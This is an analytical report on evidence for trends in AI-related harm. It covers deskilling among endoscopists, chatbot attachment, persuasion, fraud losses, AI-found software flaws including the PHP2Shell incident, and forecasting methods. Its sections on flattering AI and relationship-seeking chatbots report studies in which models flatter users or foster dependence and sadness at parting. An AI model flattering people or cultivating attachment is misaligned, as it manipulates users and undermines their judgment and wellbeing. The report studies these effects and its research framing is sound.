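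*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial that found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but there was no clear change between the first and last periods once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy.

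The two studies' results are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Both report an odds ratio, which here is the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI divided by the odds before. For the Polish doctors it was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89 (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data). For the experienced Norwegians it was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. A modest loss of skill, with a ratio of about 0.8, would fit both. The studies also counted different growths, adenomas in Poland and larger polyps in Norway. Since AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, they may never have come to rely on it.

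Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with AI. A hospital group could do so by introducing AI in some clinics, chosen at random, a year before the others and comparing how doctors in both groups perform on planned days without it.

### Attachment and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and in what they talked about. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. These differences were tiny, with a coefficient for loneliness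 of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4.

The best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study is no better than a survey at separating cause from effect. Someone who breaks up with a partner in the second week may well become lonelier and spend more time with the chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't account for events during the study.

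Across the whole study, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The 2026 Gallup survey reported in 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* is larger but has the same limitation. It covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people have an obvious reason to try an AI friend, so we would expect this pattern even if AI friends did no harm or did some good.

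Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot instead of relying on differences between users. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, ranging from a cold, formal chatbot to one that expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the same questions a month later.

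At first, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and were more likely to want AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for mental or social wellbeing.

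In some experiments, AI companions reduce loneliness for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot over a week, and on most days less lonely than a control group. However, loneliness also fell in the control group, and the analysis included only people who completed all seven days, which may leave out those who got nothing from the chatbot. People could also feel less lonely after each conversation and still see no benefit after a month.

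Nearly all of these experiments involved adults. The deaths that led to lawsuits against chatbot companies mostly involved teenagers, and researchers can't ethically give a distressed teenager a chatbot they expect to do harm. We may have to keep relying on surveys, company data and court records to study the people at greatest risk.

### From a measured effect to a trend

An experiment estimates harm per exposure for one system, one group of people and one date. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects can matter when hundreds of millions of people use AI. That is true of the amount of harm but says nothing about its growth. Harm grows if newer models affect people more strongly, if the effect builds up with longer use, or if more people are exposed. The evidence on each is patchy:

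| Mechanism | Newer models | Longer use | Wider exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Larger models persuade better if their later training is the same; no clear pattern among companies' own models | Most of the effect of one conversation fades within months; repeated persuasion untested | Persuasive conversations outside experiments not counted |
| Flattery | Eleven models compared, but not over time | Shift towards AI advice appears early in a three-week study and persists | Surveys show that many young people seek advice from AI, but not how fast this is growing |
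| Reliance and skill | No comparison | Two studies of doctors, with different results | Skills of the wider population not tracked |
| Attachment | Models became more relationship-seeking from 2023 to 2025; users' attachment to them not compared | Sadness at parting rises over four weeks, mostly in the last | Companion use measured at single dates |

Persuasion is the only mechanism for which researchers have measured the effect on people across many models. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. If that relationship held, and computing power kept growing 4.2-fold a year as it has since 2010, AI would become about one point more persuasive each year. But among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, a tenfold increase added only 0.3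 points, and the true figure could easily be zero. At that rate, persuasiveness would rise by 0.2 points a year, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 1.2.

The training that companies give a model after pretraining seems to affect its persuasiveness more than its size does. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though about the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was probably several times larger. Such jumps are hard to extrapolate because they depend on companies' decisions. There may also be a psychological limit to how far anyone can be persuaded in one conversation.

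Comparing the 2025 and 2026 experiments does not establish a trend either. The AI's effect was about 13 points in 2026, compared with 9.4 points in the average condition in 2025. But in 2026 the researchers used the best instructions from the earlier work, and debaters had picked ten issues on which they expected to argue well. Either change could explain the larger effect, even if the models had not improved.

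Effects that fade can still add up if people encounter them often, but only to a point. Suppose that one conversation a month moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and that 40% of whatever shift has built up survives to the next month. Just after each conversation, the total shift is

10 + 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points.

It gets close to that figure within about four months and then stops growing. The real limit might be higher, because the 2026 follow-up found that 14% of the effect was left after five to ten months, far more than would remain if 60% disappeared every month. It might also be lower if people tire of hearing the same case. Nobody has tested this by exposing the same people to months of persuasion.

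The longer studies of flattery and attachment don't show effects growing steadily either. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift towards AI as a source of advice appeared early and persisted, although people felt increasingly understood by the flattering AI. Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at parting rose over the month, but mainly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Li and colleagues, who warned about trajectory neglect, caution that a change over time does not by itself prove a cause, so studies lasting a year would still need comparison groups.

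The clearest evidence that the models themselves have changed concerns attachment. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. The average score rose by almost one point a year. Attachment will not necessarily rise with it, because people in their experiment became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking versions and less attached to the most intense one. The typical 2025 model was still below the moderate level, so further increases could strengthen attachment for a few years and then begin to weaken it.

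The growth of ChatGPT shows that more people are using chatbots, but not all of them do so in ways that involve these mechanisms. In the survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their experiment, 33% of participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and only 4% did so daily. Repeating that question every year would show whether exposure to this risk is growing.

To find out whether the effects themselves are growing, researchers would have to repeat an experiment on new models with the same questions, instructions and kinds of participants. They would also need to include the same old model each time, in case people rather than models have changed. If the old model became less persuasive, that would be evidence that people were learning to resist. Open models suit this best because researchers can keep a copy, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model at any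 time.

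## Are fraud and cyberattacks growing because of AI?

Reported losses from internet crime have risen every year since 2019, and experiments show that chatbots can out-persuade professional canvassers. These findings alone don't establish that AI caused the losses. Fraud is a good subject for testing that claim because the FBI was publishing loss figures long before criminals had chatbots.

### Losses before and after ChatGPT

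The figures below for 2019 to 2023 come from the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, and the losses for later years come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The number of complaints in 2024 comes from Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025).

| Year | Reported losses | Change | Complaints | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | | 467,361 | $7,500 |
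| 2020 | $4.2 billion | +20% | 791,790 | $5,300 |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | 847,376 | $8,100 |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | 800,944 | $12,900 |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +22% | 880,418 | $14,200 |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | about 860,000 | $19,400 |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | 1,008,597 | $20,700 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so 2022 was in effect the last year before most criminals could use a capable chatbot. Losses were already growing by an average of 43% a year from 2019 to 2022, and the average growth rate fell to 27% a year from 2022 to 2025.

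The pandemic may have inflated the earlier rate, since complaints jumped by 69% in 2020. But even from 2015 to 2019, losses grew by roughly 35% a year from a base of about $1 billion, which is faster than they have grown since ChatGPT's release.

In dollars, though, losses grew faster after 2022, rising by $10.6 billion in three years compared with $6.8 billion in the previous three. Choosing between the two comparisons requires knowing how losses would have grown without AI, which nobody does. If losses had kept growing by 43% a year, they would have reached about $30 billion in 2025. If they had kept rising by the same number of dollars, they would have reached about $17 billion. Actual losses were more than $9 billion below the first projection and nearly $4 billion above the second, so only the second leaves extra losses that could be attributed to AI.

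Criminals also needed time to adopt the new tools, so any effect might have started later than 2022. Growth picked up in 2024 but slowed again in 2025, and three yearly changes are too few to establish an acceleration.

Since 2022, the average loss per complaint has risen by 61% and the number of complaints by 26%, so larger losses account for more of the growth in total losses than additional complaints do. In 2024, complaints fell slightly while losses rose by a third. Axios took this as a sign that scammers were getting better at tricking people, but they may also have picked richer victims. Only about 256,000 of that year's complaints involved a loss, and the average loss among those was about $65,000.

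All these figures depend on victims reporting their losses. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026), law enforcement agencies believe that only 2% to 6.7% of fraud victims do so. Another US agency, the Federal Trade Commission, received reports of $12.5 billion in losses for 2024 and estimated the true total at $196 billion. Because so few victims report, a small rise in reporting can look like a large rise in fraud. If the share of losses that victims report rose from 4% to 5%, then even with no increase in fraud, the reported total would grow by 25%, almost as much as the rise in 2025.

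### What the FBI counts as AI-related

In 2025, the FBI labeled 2.2% of complaints as "AI Related", and these accounted for 4.3% of losses. The label means that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so a complaint can receive it without an investigator confirming that AI was used.

This definition misses victims who didn't know the scammers had used AI, and it can include cases in which the scammers used none. For example, someone who lost money to a fake fund that promised profits from "AI trading" would meet the definition even if the scammers wrote every message themselves. Such cases could matter because investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses.

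The FBI notes that losses from all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, and says this demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap between total losses and those reported as involving AI doesn't demonstrate it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers did not use AI.

Even if every case were labelled correctly, the labels would show only that criminals used AI. AI caused a loss only if the criminal would have failed, stolen less or never contacted the victim without it. Many scammers who now use chatbots to write to victims were already making a living with prewritten scripts.

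The label leaves AI's share of the increase very uncertain. If AI caused all $893 million of the labelled losses, and none of this fraud existed in 2024, then AI would explain about a fifth of the increase, because total losses would have risen by 20% without it instead of 26%. But if only one in five of the losses that AI caused were labelled, the true figure would be about $4.5 billion, more than the whole increase of $4.3 billion. And if most of the labelled scams would have worked without AI, it would explain very little of the increase.

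### Which comparison would isolate AI's share?

Cryptocurrency and forced labour could also explain much of the growth in reported losses. Losses from cryptocurrency investment scams rose from $2.57 billion in 2022 to $7.2 billion in 2025, which accounts for 44% of the growth in all reported losses. The FBI says that organised criminals in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. Chatbots may help these workers hold more conversations in better English. But cryptocurrency lets victims send large sums abroad quickly, and trafficking supplies the workers, so the scams could have grown without AI.

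A fairer test would compare frauds that AI makes easier with similar frauds that it doesn't, before and after criminals had the tools:

effect of AI ≈ growth in frauds that AI helps − growth in similar frauds that it doesn't.

Economists call this method *difference in differences*. Anything that pushes up both kinds of fraud equally, such as inflation or a greater willingness to report, cancels out. The method works only if the two kinds would have grown at the same rate without AI.

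The comparison of crime types in the FBI's 2025 report allows a rough attempt, although it goes back only to 2023, when ChatGPT was already available:

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change | AI-related share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4,570 million | $8,649 million | +89% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $2,947 million | $3,047 million | +3% | 1.0% |
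| Romance and confidence | $653 million | $929 million | +42% | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $798 million | +102% | 0.9% |
| Credit card and cheque | $174 million | $283 million | +63% | 0.6% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier and persuade a company to send them money. Losses from it rose by less than inflation, although fluent text and cloned voices should be ideal for this kind of fraud. Losses doubled for government impersonation scams, which use similar tricks on individuals. Credit card and cheque fraud grew faster than romance scams, even though it often requires no conversation with the victim and romance scams depend almost entirely on conversation.

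We would not expect this pattern if persuasive AI were the main cause. AI could still be part of the explanation if companies have protected themselves by confirming payments through a second channel, as the FBI advises, while individuals have not. That would fit the prediction that AI-driven losses grow most slowly where someone makes a second check. The growth of the call centres behind many government-impersonation scams would explain the difference just as well.

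The FBI may also have changed how it records age or type of crime. People aged 60 or over filed 2,856 complaints about phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or payment details) in 2023 and 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints from all ages fell by a third. Criminals are unlikely to have switched targets that completely, so a change in recording is the likelier reason.

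Comparing countries by language could be a better test, because chatbots and voice cloning worked well in English before they worked well in many smaller languages. If AI drives fraud, losses should accelerate in each country soon after the tools start working well in its language, and not before. Researchers would need loss figures from many countries, collected in the same way each year, and would have to allow for criminals moving into a country for other reasons.

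Investigators could also take a random sample of complaints from each year since 2019 and look for traces of AI in the saved messages and recordings. That would replace victims' guesses with a consistent measure of how often criminals use AI. Researchers would still need to know how many people these scammers contact. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating exposure to voice-clone fraud by combining census data on age with surveys that ask people whether anyone has tried to scam them.

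AI probably adds something to fraud losses, since it makes persuasion easier and criminals have a strong incentive to use it. But we can't tell from public data whether it caused 2% or 50% of the recent growth. Respondents quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) expect AI-enabled deception to be a main driver of future losses, but their expectation isn't evidence of how much AI has contributed so far.

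### From what AI can do to what attackers do

Hacking barely affects the FBI's totals. The five types of crime that the FBI groups as cyber threats, including ransomware and data breaches, account for $518 million of the losses reported in 2025, or 2.5%. Attacks on computer systems could double without visibly changing the overall trend. The case that AI is making them worse therefore depends on a chain:

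what models can do → flaws found → flaws exploited → losses.

Evidence about one link says only a little about the next.

AI's ability to attack computers has grown very quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had no human help, but the network was undefended and their safeguards were off. The test shows what a determined attacker might do with such a model, but not how many attackers have access to one or how often real defenders would stop them.

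The number of known software flaws has also grown quickly. More than 100,000 were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck, which supplied the figures, attributes most of the increase to AI. The first 100,000 on record took 18 and a half years to accumulate, according to a post by the researcher Jerry Gamblin quoted in Blaze Media's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026).

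This count measures how many software flaws are found, and its relation to harm is unclear. A flaw found in 2026 may have been in the software for ten years. If the developers fix it before an attacker finds it, the discovery makes users safer. But publishing a flaw also shows attackers where to look, and many users are slow to install updates.

VulnCheck's figures also show that attackers are exploiting about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. That sounds reassuring, but a constant share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

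1.4% × 50,000 = 700

1.4% × 100,000 = 1,400.

For the number of exploited flaws to stay at 700, the share of flaws exploited would have had to fall to 0.7%. That would have happened if AI had only found thousands of obscure flaws that no criminal wanted. The share didn't fall that far, so attackers are either exploiting the additional flaws about as often as the earlier ones or have become more active in general. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit the most recent flaws.

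None of this shows that the attackers used AI. Defenders might use AI to find a flaw and publish it, and criminals might then exploit it by hand. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of the number of victims, because criminals might use one flaw against a dozen companies and another against a million.

Official records are weakest on losses. Complaints to the FBI about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose by 28% between 2023 and 2025, from 2,825 to 3,611. Reported losses fell by 46% over the same period, from $59.6 million to $32.3 million. The FBI normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and repair costs, and some victims give no figure, so ransomware has not necessarily become less harmful. When the FBI got inside the systems of a ransomware gang called Hive, it found that only about 20% of the gang's victims had reported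 the crime.

The AI label is even less useful for ransomware. It covers 16 complaints in 2025, with total losses of $0. A company whose files are locked has no obvious way to tell whether the attacker used an AI model.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, many people feared that a single event would turn the rise in discovered software flaws into mass harm. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known together as PHP2Shell. An attacker who exploited them could take over a web server without a password.

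People and AI both helped to find the flaws. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026), a PHP developer had noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, but the maintainers had more pressing problems and could not agree on a safe repair. In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif showed how an attacker could use it, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* said that Calif's researchers had used an AI model but a human had decided where to look. AI seems to have completed a discovery that people had begun two years earlier, so it is hard to say whether this flaw should count as found "because of AI".

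News of the flaws leaked a day before the fixes were ready. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reported that French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. The number soon reached millions.

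Many of these attempts were probably harmless, since some companies were checking whether their own sites were vulnerable. Another internet company, Fastly, reports in *PHP2Shell* that it stored roughly 250,000 requests from tools named after the flaws, and that about a third were labelled as defensive. Attackers could also use that label, so the true share is uncertain.

Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reported that by 26 October, attackers had successfully exploited the flaws on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to record them. The US cybersecurity agency added the flaws to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack the same day. Amazon had already warned that attackers were exploiting the flaws on a large scale, but Infosecurity Magazine noted that it was unclear whether those attempts would work against real systems. Nobody had confirmed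 successful attacks on a mass scale.

Confirmed victims soon followed, but they were few. The security company Dream found that Chinese hackers had broken into 25 servers, some of which reportedly belonged to organisations linked to the US government. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) called these break-ins the first confirmed successes. About three weeks after the fixes, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat had been overblown. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

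The disaster was probably avoided because the flaws were hard to exploit outside a laboratory. TechRadar mentions a common security feature that got in the attackers' way by moving a program's data to unpredictable places in memory. Quick action by website owners is a less likely explanation. A survey reported in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) found 32.5 million PHP services still running vulnerable versions nearly a week after the fixes, about three-quarters of those that revealed their version. Some of them were safe, because suppliers often repair software without changing its version number, but attackers probably still had millions of targets. If quick action did prevent the disaster, its absence does not show that the warnings were wrong.

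AI was speeding up the discovery of serious flaws, even though a forecast of a mass takeover of websites by the end of October would have been wrong. In November, researchers using AI found another critical flaw in PHP, and again there were no known attacks at first. Flaws can also do damage quickly. In July, attackers began scanning for a serious flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, as soon as researchers disclosed it. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) reports that the security company soon saw signs of intrusion on its customers' systems.

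PHP2Shell may also have done more damage than the confirmed cases show. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* explains that attackers could use one form of the flaw to read passwords from a server's memory without leaving a malicious program for investigators to find. Criminals often sell stolen passwords and use them weeks later, so a company robbed in January may never connect the theft to a password taken in October.

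A forecast of the event would also have depended on the question's deadline and the evidence it required. The hackers that Dream identified began their attacks on 23 October, but Dream's findings came out only after 26 October. A question asking whether anyone would confirm a break-in at a real organisation by 26 October would probably have resolved as "no", even if the hackers had already broken into one.

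## How is a harm trend projected and backtested?

To project a harm trend, a forecaster chooses a series of past measurements, fits a curve to it, extends the curve and states how far off the result might be. A backtest checks the method by forecasting past years, using only data from before each one. The FBI's loss figures for 2019 to 2025 cover enough years to illustrate each step, regardless of how much of the losses AI caused.

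### Curves that agree about the past

Most projections use one of three shapes. A linear curve adds the same amount every year, and an exponential curve multiplies by the same factor:

linear: losses = *a* + *b* × years

exponential: losses = *a* × (1 + *g*)^years

A saturating curve starts out like an exponential but levels off below a ceiling. Its usual form is an S-curve:

losses = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−*r* × (years − *m*)))

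where *m* is the point at which losses reach half the ceiling and *r* sets how steeply they rise. Fitting a curve means finding the values of these constants that make the squared gaps between the curve and the data as small as possible. For the FBI's figures, that gives:

| Curve | Typical gap, 2019–2025 | Projection for 2028 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, adding $2.95 billion a year | $1.0 billion | $28 billion | $34 billion |
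| Exponential, growing 32% a year | $0.7 billion | $50 billion | $87 billion |
| S-curve with a ceiling of $40 billion | $0.4 billion | $32 billion | $36 billion |
| S-curve with a ceiling of $60 billion | $0.5 billion | $37 billion | $46 billion |

All four curves stay close to the seven known figures, yet the highest projection for 2030 is two and a half times the lowest. The S-curves fit slightly better, but they have an extra constant to adjust, and the two ceilings fit the data almost equally well. The projection also depends on the fitting method. Many analysts fit an exponential to the logarithms of the data, so that a 10% miss in 2019 counts as much as a 10% miss in 2025. Using that method here raises the growth rate to 36% and the 2030 projection to $107 billion.

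### Why intervals are usually too narrow

A projection should come with a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 90%. The standard calculation uses the scatter of past data around the curve. For the exponential in the table, it gives roughly $70 billion to $110 billion in 2030. This calculation assumes that the exponential is the right curve, so the other curves' projections all fall outside the interval.

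Trying many curves and reporting the best one makes the problem worse. Someone who tests 200 trading strategies on old prices will find one that looks excellent by luck. In *The Validation Crisis*, a self-published book, Saks (2026), an engineer who builds trading systems, argues that most well-known forecasts of AI progress have this fault. Saks proposes widening a forecast's interval according to how many versions the forecaster tried, though forecasters rarely disclose that number. Before doing the calculation, Saks predicted that this method would make one prominent forecast's interval at least 2.3 times as wide. The result was only 1.285 times as wide, and Saks reports the prediction as failed.

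### Backtests and baselines

In a rolling backtest, the forecaster uses, for example, data up to 2020 to forecast 2021, then adds the true figure for 2021 and forecasts 2022, and so on. The average error means little on its own, so the forecaster compares it with that of a *naive baseline*, a simple rule that any serious method ought to beat.

The simplest baseline for the FBI's figures is that next year's losses will equal this year's. From 2021 to 2025, it missed by an average of $3.3 billion. A rule that losses grow by the same percentage as the year before missed by an average of $1.7 billion, and a rule that they grow by the same dollar amount missed by $1.2 billion. That slightly favours linear growth, but most of the difference between the two growth rules comes from 2023, when the percentage rule predicted $15.4 billion and the actual figure was $12.5 billion.

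Errors also grow as forecasts look further ahead. Extending the average growth from 2019 to 2022 out to 2025 misses by about $9 billion if growth is assumed to be a constant percentage, and by about $4 billion if it is assumed to be a constant dollar amount. A method that works one year ahead may do badly three or five years ahead.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, backtested eight curves on four measures of what AI models can do. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. For three of the measures, the best forecasts up to six months ahead used two lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI concluded that progress had accelerated, but it couldn't determine the growth rate because several other curves did nearly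 as well. On the fourth measure, a single straight line did best.

### The hackathon forecast of AI incidents

In 2025, the winning team at a forecasting hackathon, a short research competition, applied these steps to the AI Incident Database. It forecast that recorded incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030.

Its main model was a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, in which the expected number of incidents grows by a constant factor each year. The team let the growth rate change in 2021, when the count started to climb faster, and gave recent years more weight. They used random simulations to produce a 90% interval. The median forecast rose from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with an interval for 2030 of about 1,250 to 2,500.

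For the backtest, the team forecast the count for each year from 2022 to 2024 using only counts from earlier years. The baseline forecast was the average of the previous three years' counts, scaled up by the average recent growth rate.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
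| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model has a lower average error than the baseline, but only because of 2024. The baseline was closer in the other two test years. Three test years are too few to show that one method is better, and this baseline is easy to beat when a series is growing fast, because a three-year average lags behind. If incidents grew by a steady 50% a year, the baseline would always be about 30% too low. Repeating the growth from 2022 to 2023 would have predicted 227 incidents for 2024, an error of 12, which is only slightly larger than the model's.

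The backtest provides even less evidence about the interval. The team chose the interval's width using the same three years. A narrower setting excluded the 2023 figure, so they chose one that included all three. With only three tests, the share of results inside an interval can't be 90%, because it can only be zero, a third, two-thirds or all. An interval with only a 70% chance of containing each result would still contain all three about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

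The interval for 2030 also looks too narrow. Its limits correspond to average growth of 33% and 53% a year from the 302 incidents in 2025. If growth slowed to 25% a year, there would be about 920 incidents in 2030, far below the lower limit. The backtest included no forecasts more than a year ahead.

The team's program could not forecast a fall in incidents, because it smoothed out declines in the total and stopped the forecast for any type of harm from decreasing. It would have predicted a rise or a plateau whatever the data, so its forecast isn't evidence that incidents will rise. Real counts do fall, as the database's did in 2022.

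The headline also exaggerates what the model predicted. The team got a 6 to 11-fold rise by dividing the limits for 2030 by 215, the total for 2024, which they described as the figure for 2025. The model's forecast for 2025 was 302, and dividing by that gives a rise of about 4 to 8-fold in five years.

So far, though, the model has forecast too few cases. Its forecast of 302 for 2025 was 17% below the later count of 362. Part of the gap comes from revisions to the database, which had meanwhile raised the 2024 total from 215 to 233. Raising the forecast by the same 8% gives about 327, which is 10% short. The forecast implied 40% growth from 2024, and the database recorded 55%. This is a respectable result for one year, but the team already had some of the 2025 data when it made the forecast. These are also counts of recorded cases, which can rise without any rise in harm.

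### How later knowledge leaks into a backtest

A backtest is fair only if the forecaster uses nothing learned after the forecast date. Researchers call the use of later information *leakage*. The hackathon team's forecast for 2022 used only counts up to 2021, but the team let the growth rate change in 2021 because they had seen what happened next. A forecaster at the end of 2021 would have seen only one year of faster growth and might have dismissed it as a fluke.

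Revised data cause leakage too. The 2021 count that the team downloaded in 2025 included cases that volunteers had added in the meantime. The database has kept weekly snapshots since March 2021, so a stricter backtest could use the numbers as they stood at the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from finance. The energy company Enron drastically restated several years of earnings in 2002, and many data providers now list only the corrected figures, which no investor could have seen before the restatement.

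Paleka and colleagues focus mainly on language models, which researchers increasingly use as forecasters. The training data of a 2026 model may well include the number of AI incidents the database recorded in 2024, so its "forecast" for that year could simply repeat that number. Testing the model only on events after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data are supposed to end, reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 said it didn't know when the US and Chinese presidents met that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It might have guessed, because the visit was already under discussion in October.

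Search engines can also leak later information into a backtest, because their rankings can reflect what people cared about later even if the pages are old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic.

The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose researchers in 2025 test a model only on questions that have already been settled, including an old one about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if she had died, and a model that has the date of the test can infer that the answer is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had a giveaway of this kind, as did at least 10% in another.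 Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

Even slight leakage can make a forecaster look much better. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull towards the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

where *w* runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (the model remembers the answer). Suppose that a model would honestly give an event a 60% chance, and the event happens. The Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If leakage pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, it becomes 80% and the score drops to 0.04. Half the leaked information has removed three-quarters of the error.

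The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than after it. Zhang and Stadie show that this check fails. It flagged four of the five leading models they tested on questions whose answers the models could not have seen, because a model has more legitimate background information about the period just before its cutoff than about later months. They suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy right at the cutoff, since the benefit of legitimate information should fade gradually, or comparing the model with another that could not have seen any of the answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify what period their information comes from.

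### Which trend should a forecaster extend?

A backtest can be flawless and still test the wrong series. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an Epoch AI newsletter, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but fails for tasks it can't do at all. Erdil reprints a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, the abilities people talked about most by 2025.

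Harm records also leave out kinds of harm that have not yet occurred. Every case in an incident database up to 2021 predates ChatGPT, so a curve fitted to those cases could have accounted for harm from ChatGPT only by accident. The total may keep rising as projected because new kinds of harm happen to replace old ones, but the fitted curve is no reason to expect that.

Erdil instead reasons from causes. The human brain shows that a system with a certain amount of computing power and data can do any task that people do, so AI developers lack a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one will take a total of between 10³⁰ computing operations, a high estimate of what developers had already used, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit for what evolution could have used. Erdil treats each of the fifteen tenfold steps in that range as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Developers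 might cover three of them by 2030, giving a 3 ÷ 15 = 20% chance. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but argues that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

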